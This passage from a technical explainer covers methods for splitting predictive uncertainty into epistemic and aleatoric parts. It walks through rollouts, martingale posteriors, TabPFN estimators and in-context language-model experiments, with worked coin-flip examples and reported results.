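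1. Start from the context of 7 heads and 3 tails and simulate the next flip from the forecast, with a 2/3 chance of heads.
2. Add the simulated flip to the context and run the predictor again. The forecast rises to 9/13 after a head and falls to 8/13 after a tail.
3. Continue until there are N simulated flips, then calculate the fraction of heads in the whole sequence.
4. Repeat the rollout R times from the original context and take the variance of the R fractions.

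Each simulated head makes later heads more likely, so different rollouts settle at different fractions of heads. If the predictor is Bayes-optimal and the rollouts are very long, these fractions follow the posterior, Beta(8, 4), and their variance of 0.0171 is the epistemic part. Subtracting it from the total variance of 0.2222 leaves an aleatoric part of 0.2051. If the rollouts start from an empty context, the fractions follow the prior instead.

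By de Finetti's theorem, each rollout is equivalent to flipping a coin whose bias is drawn from the posterior, so the rollout's long-run fraction of heads is a draw from the posterior. The simulated flips make explicit the posterior that the forecasts imply, but add no information about the real coin. In regression, the quantity computed from each rollout is a fitted line instead of a fraction, and in a Markov chain it is a table of transition frequencies.

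Fong, Holmes and Walker's version works without exchangeability, as long as the forecasts form a martingale when the predictor generates the data. This means that simulated items don't change the forecast on average. By Doob's martingale convergence theorem, the forecast then converges to a limit in almost every rollout. The distribution of these limits is called the martingale posterior, and its mean equals the current forecast. The martingale posterior equals the ordinary posterior if the predictor is Bayes-optimal for an exchangeable source, but it can be obtained without writing down a prior or a model of the data.

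### How long the rollouts must be

Real rollouts stop after N flips, before the fractions have settled. For the coin, the resulting error follows from the earlier result on how fast the epistemic variance falls. Starting from the Beta(8, 4) posterior, the share that remains on average after N simulated flips is

12/13 × 13/14 × … × (N + 11)/(N + 12) = 12/(N + 12)

The variance of the updated forecast across rollouts accounts for the rest, a share of N/(N + 12), so 12 simulated flips recover half of the epistemic variance. After n real flips of a coin from the bag, the share is N/(N + n + 2), so the rollouts must be several times as long as the context to recover a large share. With 1,000 real flips, recovering nine tenths takes 9,018 simulated flips.

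The error also depends on what is calculated at the end of each rollout. The table shows the variance across rollouts as a percentage of the true epistemic variance, for a Bayes-optimal predictor after 7 heads in 10 flips.

| Simulated flips | Updated forecast | Fraction of heads, all flips | Fraction of heads, simulated flips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 11% | 1,300% |
| 12 | 50% | 60% | 200% |
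| 108 | 90% | 93% | 111% |
| 450 | 97% | 98% | 103% |

The fraction among simulated flips alone gives too large a variance because it includes the randomness of those flips. With a single simulated flip, the fraction's variance equals the whole predictive variance. For an exact predictor, the true value therefore lies between the first and last columns.

The standard error of a variance estimated from R rollouts is roughly √(2/R) of its value, which is 14% for 100 rollouts and 4.5% for 1,000. The estimate requires R × N runs of the network in total.

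Using the covariance of two simulated flips avoids the truncation error but takes about 17,000 simulated pairs to bring the standard error down to 10%. Calculating the covariance directly from the predicted probabilities also avoids sampling noise but is sensitive to small forecast errors.

Longer rollouts also give the predictor more chances to depart from Bayesian behaviour. Falck and colleagues note that even if the chance is small at each step, the chance of at least one departure grows quickly with length. A 1% chance per step becomes 63% over 100 steps.

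### Posteriors recovered from trained transformers

Aswadi and colleagues applied predictive Monte Carlo to small transformers in 2026. They trained one transformer on sequences of up to 511 coin flips, with the coins' biases drawn uniformly. From an empty context, 1,000 rollouts of 450 flips closely reproduced the uniform prior, and from a context with 5 heads in 32 flips, they closely reproduced the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28). With rollouts of this length, even an exact predictor would show only about 94% of that posterior's variance.

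In the other experiments, each transformer trained on a fixed set of latent parameters, such as eight urns with different proportions of balls in 12 colours. The Bayes-optimal posterior for that training data assigns probability only to those eight urns. Aswadi and colleagues compared the recovered posterior with this "memorizing" posterior and with a "generalizing" one, which allows every possible urn.

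With eight training urns, the recovered posterior matched the memorizing one. With more urns, it moved towards the generalizing posterior, although the memorizing one remained optimal for the training data. At the context length tested, 16 draws, the recovered posteriors showed this change but a comparison of the forecasts did not. During training with 32 urns, the recovered posterior first approached the generalizing one and later moved to the memorizing one.

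The regression tasks had eight unknown weights. When a transformer was trained on eight tasks, the posterior recovered from its rollouts matched the memorizing posterior if the context came from one of those tasks. If the context came from a new task, the recovered posterior matched neither candidate. Aswadi and colleagues could not determine whether the network makes different inferences on unfamiliar contexts or its rollouts don't meet the conditions for recovering a posterior.

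The match was loosest for Markov chains with ten states. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that a transition table with 90 free parameters is harder to recover, especially from a network with only about 100,000 weights. Their estimator probably contributes too, because it adds one to every transition count. A 400-step rollout visits each state only about 40 times on average, so the added counts typically move each estimated probability about a fifth of the way towards 1/10.

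The researchers could check these results because they knew the exact posteriors. When a predictor has no known posterior, we can only check whether its forecasts are consistent with one another.

### Tests of the martingale property in language models

Falck and colleagues describe a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have been treated and a language model simulates the results of the others. The predicted chance of recovery should be the same on average for patient 51 and patient 100, because the simulated results in between add no evidence. Falck and colleagues call a change in this average an introspective hallucination.

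They derived two tests from this requirement. The average simulated outcome must stay constant along the rollout, and the covariance between two simulated outcomes must not depend on how far apart they are. They gave language models a list of coin flips, Gaussian measurements or short patient descriptions and compared the rollouts with those of an exact Bayesian predictor.

Most of the models passed with 50 observed flips and rollouts of 25, though GPT-4 failed in several cases. Failures were more frequent with rollouts of 100 flips. On the Gaussian data, all the models shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and on the patient descriptions both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated. On coin flips, the 170-billion-parameter GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, possibly because the two later models had been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow users' requests.

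Falck and colleagues also measured how much the fraction of heads among simulated flips varied across rollouts, and how this spread changed as the number of observed flips grew. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than for a Bayesian predictor, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. The rollouts were half as long as the context, so even an exact predictor would show about three times the true epistemic variance. The comparison is still fair because the Bayesian predictor went through the same procedure.

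A predictor can pass the martingale test and still give the wrong split. Suppose a predictor gives a 2/3 chance of heads after 7 heads in 10 flips, but then always repeats its first simulated flip. Two thirds of its rollouts continue with only heads and one third with only tails, so its average forecast stays at 2/3 and it passes. But the variance across rollouts approaches 0.2222, which would make all the uncertainty epistemic. A predictor that ignores the simulated flips and always answers 2/3 also passes, and its forecasts imply an epistemic variance of zero.

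In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the violations can be temporary. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times, with the earlier answers in the context. On a question they plotted for Llama, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then stabilised. Drift fell when they started the sequence of answers with a few sampled independently from the model, and fell further when they trained the model to make its early forecasts match its later ones.

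But the stable forecasts weren't always good. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama was 78% accurate when asked directly and only 50% accurate after repeated answering without starting answers. Five starting answers restored accuracy to 78% and reduced the drift, but the calibration error on this test rose from 0.13 to 0.20. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities.

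A related test, from *Martingale Score* (2025), examines how a language model's beliefs change as it reasons. It fits a line that predicts each change in belief from the belief before it. A Bayesian's beliefs form a martingale, so the slope would be zero.

A model can fail such tests and still forecast well. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that a model's total log loss can stay close to that of a Bayesian predictor even when its forecasts depend on the order of the data. Small errors in each forecast add little to the log loss, but they can build up in a rollout, where every forecast affects the data for the next one. Jayasekera and colleagues avoid long rollouts for language models because they take a lot of computation and because nothing guarantees that the forecasts are exchangeable.

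### TabPFN and the need for future inputs

TabPFN, the network for predictions from tables, also fails the martingale test. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, Nagler and Rügamer (2025) therefore use it only for the first forecast. They then update the forecast after each simulated outcome with a Gaussian copula, a fixed formula that preserves the martingale property. Fortini and colleagues object that the resulting split describes a hybrid of TabPFN and the copula, because TabPFN does not influence how the forecasts change during the rollout.

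*TabMGP* (2025) uses TabPFN's own forecasts throughout. These forecasts also violated a weaker condition, which allows some drift as long as it dies away, but their intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. This suggests that the known conditions are stricter than necessary, though it doesn't show which condition is sufficient. Tests of a different condition, that the expected drifts add up to a finite total, were inconclusive for TabPFN because they needed too many simulations. Fortini and colleagues weakened this condition further by letting upward and downward drifts cancel. A small transformer trained on coin flips appeared to satisfy the new version, but results for TabPFN were still inconclusive.

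Rollouts also need future inputs. A simulated patient needs an age and a blood pressure before TabPFN can predict a diagnosis, and TabPFN doesn't model those measurements. In the regression experiments, Aswadi and colleagues could draw new inputs from the known distribution that generated the training data, but for a real table someone has to choose that distribution.

The choice of simulated inputs can determine the estimate. In the earlier two-region example, where a hidden bit fixes every label in region 1, simulating inputs only from region 0 leaves the forecast for region 1 at 50% in every rollout, so the estimated epistemic variance there is zero instead of 0.25. Predicting two labels for the same input in region 1 gives the correct covariance of 0.25 and requires no other inputs. Fortini and colleagues also avoid simulated inputs, using an estimator based only on how the forecast changes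 as the predictor reads the real data.

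## Estimating the epistemic part from past prediction updates

For a Bayes-optimal predictor, the epistemic variance equals the expected sum of the squares of all future changes in the forecast. Rollouts estimate this sum by simulating the future. Fortini, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Framework for Uncertainty Decomposition in TabPFN*, estimate it from the changes that have already happened. Their method works as follows:

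1. Feed the context to the predictor one item at a time and record the forecast gₖ after each item.
2. Compute each change, Δₖ = gₖ − gₖ₋₁.
3. Average the squared changes with weight k²: Vₙ = (1/n) Σ k²Δₖ².
4. Take Vₙ/n as the epistemic variance and subtract it from the total variance to get the aleatoric part.

The method needs no simulated items or inputs. When the forecast depends on a test input, as it does with TabPFN, the method uses the changes in the forecast for that input as rows are added to the context.

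### Where the weight k² comes from

For a coin with a uniform prior, the kth flip changes the forecast by

Δₖ = (Yₖ − gₖ₋₁) / (k + 2)

The numerator is the error of the previous forecast, and its typical size stays about the same throughout the sequence. The denominator makes the changes shrink roughly like 1/k. Multiplying Δₖ² by k² undoes this shrinkage, so every k²Δₖ² is a noisy estimate of the same number v, which for a coin is θ(1 − θ). Vₙ is the average of these estimates.

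Past changes can stand in for future ones because the future squared changes should also be about v/k². Their sum is

v/(n + 1)² + v/(n + 2)² + … ≈ v/n

Replacing v with Vₙ gives the formula.

Fortini and colleagues call their result a predictive central limit theorem. In an ordinary central limit theorem, the sum of many small random effects is approximately Gaussian. Here, the sum is the difference between the current forecast and its eventual limit, which for the coin is the bias. Under the theorem's conditions, the posterior for that limit is approximately Gaussian with mean gₙ and variance Vₙ/n, so the formula gives intervals as well as a variance. Multiplying the changes at two test inputs, instead of squaring the change at one, gives the covariance between their limits.

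### The coin example

Suppose the 7 heads and 3 tails came in the order HHTHHTHHTH. The forecast starts at 0.5.

| k | Flip | Forecast | Change | k² × change² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 0.6667 | +0.1667 | 0.0278 |
| 2 | H | 0.7500 | +0.0833 | 0.0278 |
| 3 | T | 0.6000 | −0.1500 | 0.2025 |
| 4 | H | 0.6667 | +0.0667 | 0.0711 |
| 5 | H | 0.7143 | +0.0476 | 0.0567 |
| 6 | T | 0.6250 | −0.0893 | 0.2870 |
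| 7 | H | 0.6667 | +0.0417 | 0.0851 |
| 8 | H | 0.7000 | +0.0333 | 0.0711 |
| 9 | T | 0.6364 | −0.0636 | 0.3280 |
| 10 | H | 0.6667 | +0.0303 | 0.0918 |

The last column adds up to 1.249, so Vₙ is 0.125 and the estimated epistemic variance is 0.0125. The exact value is 0.0171. Subtraction gives an aleatoric variance of 0.2097, compared with the exact 0.2051.

We should expect an error of this size from a large-sample formula at n = 10. The weight that would exactly undo the shrinkage is (k + 2)², so the first flip gets weight 1 when it should get 9. The error gets smaller as the sequence grows. For 70 heads in 100 flips, the estimate averages 0.00189 over all possible orders, 8% below the exact value of 0.00205.

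The exact posterior depends only on the counts, but Vₙ also depends on the order of the flips. Over the 120 possible orders of 7 heads and 3 tails, the estimate ranges from 0.0118 to 0.0143 and is highest when all the heads come first.

Order can matter more with TabPFN, which can't make a forecast from an empty context. Fortini and colleagues start the sum at the second row, and while all the rows so far belong to one class, they set the forecast to 0 or 1. Applying the same rule to the coin raises the estimate to 0.0270 for HHTHHTHHTH and 0.0373 when the heads come first, because the forecast stays at 1 during the run of heads and then drops abruptly at the first tail. Such a run is short when hundreds of rows are in random order, so they shuffle the rows before computing Vₙ. Averaging over several shuffles would reduce the remaining dependence on order, but computing time would increase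 in proportion to the number of shuffles.

They propose a second estimator, Uₙ, that doesn't depend on the order of the data. It replaces the average over past changes with the expected squared change from the next item, so the estimated epistemic variance is n times that expectation. For the coin, this is 10 × 0.00131 = 0.0131. With TabPFN, the calculation requires simulating the next row. Fortini and colleagues draw its input from the existing rows and its outcome from TabPFN's forecast.

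### The conditions

If the forecasts form a martingale, the expected change at every step is zero. TabPFN's forecasts don't meet this condition, so the theorem allows some drift, meaning a nonzero expected change. It requires the sum of future drifts to be much smaller than the posterior standard deviation, which is of order 1/√n. Drift this small moves the centre of the posterior by a negligible amount.

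The first version of the theorem adds up the absolute sizes of the drifts, while the later one lets upward and downward drifts cancel. If the typical drift at step k shrinks like 1/k^β, the first version requires β > 1.5, while the later one requires only β > 1 if the drifts' signs are roughly random.

The changes must also shrink at a known rate. The formula with k² assumes that the future squared changes add up to about v/n, with v greater than zero. As technical conditions, outcomes must lie in a bounded range and forecasts must vary smoothly with the input.

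A correct Bayesian predictor can violate the rate condition. If the coin's bias is known to be either 0.2 or 0.8, the forecast soon settles near one of the two values, and its changes shrink exponentially. After the flips HHTHHTHHTH, the formula gives 0.0033, more than twice the exact 0.0014. The relative error grows with more flips, because the estimate falls as 1/n² while the exact value falls exponentially.

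Changes can also shrink too slowly for the k² formula. Fortini and colleagues give a general formula for an epistemic variance that falls like 1/n^γ, where γ is at most 1. The weight becomes k^(γ+1)/γ, and Vₙ is divided by n^γ instead of n. But they use γ = 1 in all their TabPFN experiments. If the true γ is below 1, the k² formula underestimates the variance even as n grows. For large n, it gives a fraction γ/(2 − γ) of the correct value, which is one third when γ = 0.5.

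### Tests on transformers trained on coin flips

Fortini and colleagues tested the conditions on two small transformers, one trained for 600 steps and the other for 50,000. The training data were sequences of 1,024 flips from coins with uniformly distributed biases. Each transformer generated 16 sequences of 10,001 flips from its own forecasts. At every step, the researchers computed the forecasts that would follow a head and a tail, then averaged them, weighted by the predicted probabilities of heads and tails. The difference between this average and the current forecast is the drift, free of sampling error.

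The drifts averaged 4.5 millionths for the briefly trained transformer and 1.7 millionths for the other. Their sizes shrank with fitted exponents β of 1.16 and 1.11. These exponents are too small for the first version of the theorem but large enough for the later one, and the signed sums appeared to shrink as required.

The amount of training still made a large difference. After 2,000 flips, the briefly trained transformer's accumulated future drift was about 80% of the standard deviation of its remaining movement, so a Gaussian centred on the present forecast would be badly misplaced. For the fully trained transformer, the figure was about 7%. For coins that nearly always landed the same way, the briefly trained transformer also changed its forecasts too little, and its future squared changes added up to only 30% to 50% of the correct value. The fully trained transformer matched the correct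 value throughout.

These tests can reveal gross violations but can't prove a statement about infinite sequences. Most of the flips came after the 1,024 positions used in training. Numerical precision limited the tests on TabPFN itself, so we don't know whether it meets the conditions.

The formula takes much less compute than rollouts. For a context of 32 flips, it uses only the forecasts at the 32 positions, instead of the 1,000 rollouts that Aswadi and colleagues generated.

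### Coverage on TabPFN

TabPFN's implied posterior is unknown, so Fortini and colleagues tested coverage. A 95% band should contain the true probability in about 95% of repeated data sets. For each setting, they simulated 50 data sets with ten inputs per row and computed bands at 100 test points.

They compared their method with two others. One is the bootstrap, which runs TabPFN on 200 resampled versions of the data and uses the spread of its forecasts. The other is the copula method of Nagler and Rügamer, which uses TabPFN only for the first forecast. Each cell gives the coverage of the 95% bands, with their average width in brackets.

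| Data source | Rows | Past changes (Vₙ) | Bootstrap | Copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 | 97% (0.39) | 93% (0.42) | 98% (0.85) |
| Linear | 500 | 99% (0.30) | 93% (0.34) | 99% (0.70) |
| Linear | 1,000 | 100% (0.25) | 91% (0.30) | 100% (0.55) |
| Poisson | 200 | 87% (0.07) | 90% (0.13) | 30% (0.10) |
| Poisson | 500 | 90% (0.07) | 86% (0.11) | 12% (0.01) |
| Poisson | 1,000 | 98% (0.10) | 85% (0.10) | 7% (0.00) |

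In the linear source, the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus Gaussian noise, and the bands are for the probability that the outcome is at most zero. The bands from past changes were narrower than the bootstrap's and contained the true probability more often. The copula bands also contained it but were about twice as wide. At a width of 0.85, they rule out very little of the range from 0 to 1.

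The Poisson source produces counts, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 at every input. Coverage of the bands from past changes was too low with 200 rows but recovered by 1,000, while the copula bands collapsed. This may not be a fair test of the copula method, because Nagler and Rügamer's convergence proof assumes a continuous distribution and a rescaled count is still discrete.

It is harder to construct bands that contain the truth at all 100 test points at once. For the Poisson source, bands based on past prediction updates did so in 48% of data sets with 200 rows, 62% with 500, and 96% with 1,000.

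### Bands that shrink too slowly

Coverage near 100% means the bands are too wide. This is clearer for the 80% bands, whose coverage for the linear source rose from 85% with 200 rows to 96% with 1,000. At the assumed rate, going from 200 to 1,000 rows should also narrow the bands by 55%, but the linear bands narrowed by 36% and the Poisson bands widened.

One possible cause is that TabPFN's forecasts converge more slowly than the formula assumes. Nagler and Rügamer argue that this is normal when a method learns a flexible curve from many inputs. In the current version of their copula method, the updates shrink more slowly when there are more inputs. With ten inputs, their schedule corresponds to γ = 0.27. If TabPFN's forecasts followed this schedule, the k² formula would give only about 15% of the correct epistemic variance. The bands would then be too narrow, which is hard to reconcile with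 coverage near 100%.

Small errors in the forecasts are a more likely explanation, although the experiments don't isolate the cause. Slight jitter from one row to the next adds to every squared change in the forecast, and the weight k² magnifies it late in the sequence. For example, if each forecast over 1,000 flips of a coin with bias 0.7 had an independent error with standard deviation 0.001, the estimate would be about 0.0009, more than four times the exact epistemic variance of about 0.0002.

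Fortini and colleagues saw the same sensitivity when they added artificial noise to the exact coin predictor. Noise of 0.001 in the log-odds made the weighted sum of squared changes about ten times too large, and noise of 0.01 made it about a thousand times too large. To steady TabPFN's forecasts, they averaged them over shuffled versions of the table's columns, using 16 versions in the coverage tests and 64 elsewhere.

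Uₙ gave still wider bands. For the linear source with 1,000 rows, their width was 0.53, compared with 0.25 for Vₙ. Fortini and colleagues recommend Vₙ because it is simpler, takes less computation and has comparable coverage.

### Cost and the copula method's own results

TabPFN has to process the context again for every added row, so the compute needed for Vₙ grows like n³, compared with n² for a single forecast, though the same passes can be used for many test inputs. A transformer that produces forecasts at every position in one pass would reduce the growth to n².

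Nagler and Rügamer object that the method is far slower than theirs and provides no intervals for means or quantiles. The objection about means can be partly answered because TabPFN divides numerical outcomes into bins. Its forecast mean is therefore a weighted sum of bin probabilities, and the theorem's covariance matrix gives the variance of that sum. However, the coverage tests included only probabilities.

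The copula method also did better in its developers' tests than in the comparison above. They gave TabPFN 20% of the rows in each of eight real data sets and treated its forecasts from the other 80% as the truth. For the 90th percentile of the outcome, the copula method's 90% intervals had 79% to 99% coverage, compared with 57% to 90% for the bootstrap's. The copula method's coverage depended heavily on the settings, and was far too low in simulations with updates that shrink like 1/k.

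### Classification maps and inputs far from the data

For class labels, Fortini and colleagues use Vₙ/n to split the entropy into epistemic and aleatoric parts. They choose the Beta distribution with the forecast as its mean and Vₙ/n as its variance, and calculate the label's expected entropy under it. For the coin, this gives an epistemic part of 0.041 bits, compared with the exact value of 0.057 bits.

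They used this method to map TabPFN's uncertainty on two artificial problems, two interlocking crescents of points and three spiral arms. Close to the data, the maps looked reasonable. Total uncertainty was highest where the classes overlapped, and almost all of it was aleatoric. Far from the data, TabPFN gave the classes roughly equal probabilities, which hardly changed as rows were added. The method therefore assigned these regions low epistemic and high aleatoric uncertainty, although a lack of data is a standard reason for high epistemic uncertainty.

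Other tests gave the expected pattern. With a single input and yes-or-no labels, epistemic uncertainty was highest outside the range of the data and mostly fell as the context grew. When the researchers left a gap in the middle of the inputs, the bands widened inside it for six of seven data sources. On survey data about 753 married women, the bands for the probability of being in the labour force were narrowest at typical family incomes and widened at high ones. In these cases, rows elsewhere in the table still changed the forecast where data were sparse.

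The method fails when no available row changes the forecast. In Young's two-region example, labels from region 0 never change the forecast for region 1, so Vₙ is zero there. Subtracting Vₙ from the total variance then classifies all of it as aleatoric, when all of it is epistemic.

Vₙ estimates only the part that Young calls sample-reducible, and zero is correct for that part in region 1. The error comes from the subtraction, which counts everything else as aleatoric. Someone who took the maps at face value would conclude that labels far from the data are inherently random, when the context just contains no examples from there.

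## Language models: added queries and unclear questions

A language model can learn a task from worked examples in its prompt. If its forecasts behave like a posterior predictive distribution, the variance split applies to them, with the examples as the context D. But the posterior is hidden, and long rollouts fail the martingale test. Jayasekera and colleagues therefore simulate only one step, adding a single imagined example to the prompt and measuring how much variance remains.

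### A bound from one imagined answer

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a query z, which is an input that could have been among the examples, and record the model's forecast for its answer.
2. For each possible answer u, add the pair (z, u) to the prompt and record the variance of the new forecast for the original question.
3. Average these variances, weighting each answer by its forecast probability.
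4. Repeat with other queries and keep the smallest average.

For a Bayes-optimal predictor, this average is never smaller than the aleatoric variance. Write U for the imagined answer. The law of total variance holds for every value of U, and averaging it over U gives

E[Var(Y | U, D) | D] = E[v(θ) | D] + E[Var(m(θ) | U, D) | D]

The first term on the right is the aleatoric variance, and the second can't be negative. So the left side is an upper bound on the aleatoric variance, and the total variance minus the left side is a lower bound on the epistemic variance. The lower bound leaves out the epistemic variance that would remain, on average, after the imagined answer. The proof assumes that Y and U are independent given θ and that U follows the model's own forecast.

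For the coin that has shown 7 heads in 10 flips, one imagined flip leaves an average variance of 0.2209, compared with the true aleatoric variance of 0.2051. Subtracting 0.2209 from the total variance of 0.2222 gives an epistemic estimate of 0.0013, one thirteenth of the true value of 0.0171. The entropy version recovers a similarly small share, 0.004 of 0.057 bits. With more imagined flips, the recovered share would grow as it does for rollouts, reaching half after 12. But each combination of imagined answers requires its own prompt, and Jayasekera and colleagues use a single query to save computation.

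The recovered share also shrinks as the context grows. Before any flips, one imagined flip recovers a third of the epistemic variance, 0.0278 out of 0.0833. After ten flips, the true epistemic variance has fallen by a factor of 5 and the bound by a factor of 21. The bound can therefore help rank inputs, but it is a poor measure of how much uncertainty is epistemic.

The choice of query can matter even more. In Young's two-region example, the method recovers the full epistemic variance of 0.25 from one imagined label in region 1, because that label reveals the hidden bit, but it recovers none of the variance from an imagined label in region 0.

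If the query repeats the test input and the answer is yes or no, the same forecasts also give the epistemic variance exactly. Let p be the present forecast, and let p₁ and p₀ be the forecasts after an imagined yes and an imagined no. Then

- lower bound = p(1 − p)(p₁ − p₀)²
- epistemic variance = p(1 − p)(p₁ − p₀)

The second line is the covariance, derived earlier, of two answers to the same question. For the coin, p₁ − p₀ is 9/13 − 8/13 = 1/13, and squaring it makes it 13 times smaller. Still, the bound works with queries that differ from the test input, and it can't be negative if the forecasts are coherent.

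### Choosing queries and rejecting incoherent ones

Jayasekera and colleagues compared four kinds of query on a task with one numerical input and a yes-or-no label: the test input itself, a slightly noisy copy of it, random inputs, and inputs chosen by Bayesian optimisation. Repeating the test input gave the lowest bounds with two Qwen 2.5 models, while noisy copies gave slightly lower ones with Llama 3.1 8B. But repeated inputs produced the least coherent forecasts, so they mostly used noisy copies. For questions in words, a language model writes rephrased versions of the question instead.

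Two further steps bring the forecasts closer to Bayesian ones. A language model's forecast depends on the order of the examples in its prompt, so the method averages forecasts over several random orders. It then checks the martingale property, which requires that the imagined answer leave the forecast unchanged on average.

Suppose a predictor raised its forecast for the coin from 2/3 to 0.9 after an imagined head and to 0.8 after an imagined tail. The average forecast would be 0.87, and the average remaining variance would be 0.113, which is far below the true aleatoric variance and so isn't an upper bound on it. To exclude such cases, the method rejects the queries with the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average forecast and the original one.

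Jayasekera and colleagues set the filter's threshold relative to the candidate queries, so enough of them always pass, even if all of them are incoherent. They also acknowledge that passing doesn't guarantee Bayesian behaviour. For example, the predictor described earlier that always repeats its first simulated flip passes perfectly, and the method then assigns it an aleatoric variance of zero. Keeping the smallest of several noisy estimates also tends to make the result too low.

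### Results on maps, bandits and unfamiliar questions

When Qwen 2.5 14B had 30 examples from the two interlocking crescents in its prompt, aleatoric uncertainty was high along the boundary between the classes and epistemic uncertainty grew with distance from the examples, as expected. The method based on TabPFN's past updates had instead shown low epistemic uncertainty far from the data. The results probably differ because the imagined example lies next to the test point, so it can change the forecast there even when no real example does.

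A bandit problem tests whether the split leads to better decisions. An agent repeatedly chooses among five buttons that pay 0 or 1 with unknown probabilities. The best button pays with probability p + 0.1 and the others with probability p − 0.1. In each of 200 rounds, the agent picks the button with the highest value of

predicted payoff + α × uncertainty

The uncertainty term makes the agent try buttons it has little information about. Total variance works badly as this term when p is above one half, because the best button is then the least noisy. At p = 0.7, the best button has variance 0.16 and the others 0.24. With α = 5, an agent with the exact probabilities would score the best button at 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and the others at 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8, and so would never choose the best one.

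The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 14B. Regret is the average payoff lost per round, and an agent that always picks a wrong button has a regret of 0.2. Each setting had ten runs, and the "worst runs" are the three with the highest regret.

| p | α | Worst runs, epistemic | Worst runs, total | All runs, epistemic | All runs, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.147 | 0.196 | 0.087 | 0.100 |
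| 0.5 | 5 | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.100 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.068 | 0.035 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.140 | 0.199 | 0.105 | 0.158 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.092 | 0.199 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.135 | 0.195 | 0.092 | 0.151 |

At p = 0.7 and α = 2, the worst runs had a regret of 0.092 with epistemic variance and 0.199 with total variance. A regret of 0.199 means that the agent chose a wrong button almost every time. Total variance hardly falls as a button is tried more often, so it gives the agent little reason to go back to neglected buttons.

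(The 0.035 in the table must be a mistake. Three runs out of ten with an average regret of 0.198 already bring the overall average to at least 0.059. The same figure appears in the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where it is consistent with the rest of the row.)

Averaged over all runs, epistemic variance gave lower regret than total variance in all six comparisons across the three language models tested at p = 0.7, but total variance gave the lower regret in five of six at p = 0.5. All the buttons are equally noisy at p = 0.5, so total variance doesn't favour the wrong ones. Epistemic variance with α = 5 also led to too much exploration. With Qwen 2.5 14B, even the least-used button got about 12% of the rounds.

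The results for detecting unfamiliar questions were also mixed. The prompt contained 15 yes-or-no questions from one collection. Half of the test questions came from the same collection and half from another. The scores measure how well each kind of uncertainty separated the questions from the other collection from the rest, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

| Examples in the prompt | Unfamiliar questions | Epistemic | Total |
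|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general reading) | HotpotQA | 0.600 | 0.355 |
| BoolQ | PubMedQA | 0.395 | 0.570 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step, from Wikipedia) | BoolQ | 0.780 | 0.712 |
| HotpotQA | PubMedQA | 0.775 | 0.754 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | BoolQ | 0.471 | 0.679 |
| PubMedQA | HotpotQA | 0.483 | 0.382 |

Epistemic uncertainty did better than total uncertainty in four of the six pairings, but it did worse than chance in three. A model pretrained on many such questions may not have high epistemic uncertainty about them just because they differ from the 15 in its prompt.

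In a third test, the model declined to answer the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty. On 60 computer science questions, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 85.2% when the researchers used the aleatoric estimate and to 83.3% when they used total uncertainty. The two results differ by one correct answer among the 54 remaining questions.

### Entropy over tokens, sequences and meanings

These tests used yes-or-no answers, labels or numbers. Free text has no natural numerical scale, so researchers use the entropy split instead.

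A language model forecasts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The simplest approach is to apply the entropy split to each forecast. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales, 2021) extended the split to both tokens and whole sequences, according to *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026). The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities. By the chain rule for mutual information, the epistemic part for the whole answer is the sum of the epistemic parts for each token, given the tokens before it. Estimating these terms requires samples of θ, which usually come from an ensemble of models.

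Sequence entropy treats different wordings as different answers. If a model asked for the capital of France has a one-half probability of writing "Paris" and a one-half probability of writing "It's Paris", its sequence entropy is one bit. Its semantic entropy, which is computed over meanings, is zero because both answers mean the same thing.

To calculate it, Vashurin and colleagues sample answers from several models and pool them. Every model then assigns a probability to every answer in the pool, because a model may give a high probability to an answer it didn't happen to produce. A separate language model checks whether two answers imply each other, and those that do count as one meaning. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings. Variance can then be used again, since each meaning can be treated as its own yes-or-no outcome.

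Some recent methods do not need an ensemble. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) take θ to be the network's weights and estimate how much a token's probability p would vary if the weights changed slightly. They assume all the weights vary independently by the same small amount. The variance of p is then approximately proportional to the squared length of its gradient, which measures how sensitive p is to each weight. For the aleatoric part, they use both p(1 − p) and the entropy of the whole forecast.

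They tracked these quantities through the reasoning that five small language models wrote before answering, and trained a classifier on the measurements to predict whether the final answer would be correct. On school mathematics problems, the classifier's scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, where 0.5 is again chance. In the best case, it scored 0.80 using only the first 300 tokens. On logic puzzles, the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. The aleatoric measures predicted errors slightly better than the epistemic one.

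*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats larger logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, as a sign of more evidence. This lets it estimate the epistemic and aleatoric parts from a single pass. But adding the same constant to every logit leaves those probabilities unchanged, so log loss doesn't train the network to make the logits' overall level reflect the amount of evidence.

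### Clarifying the question

A question can also leave out information needed to answer it. Vashurin and colleagues give the example "Who won the race?" Even a model that had learned the result of every race couldn't answer, and more training data wouldn't help, but the user could say which race they meant.

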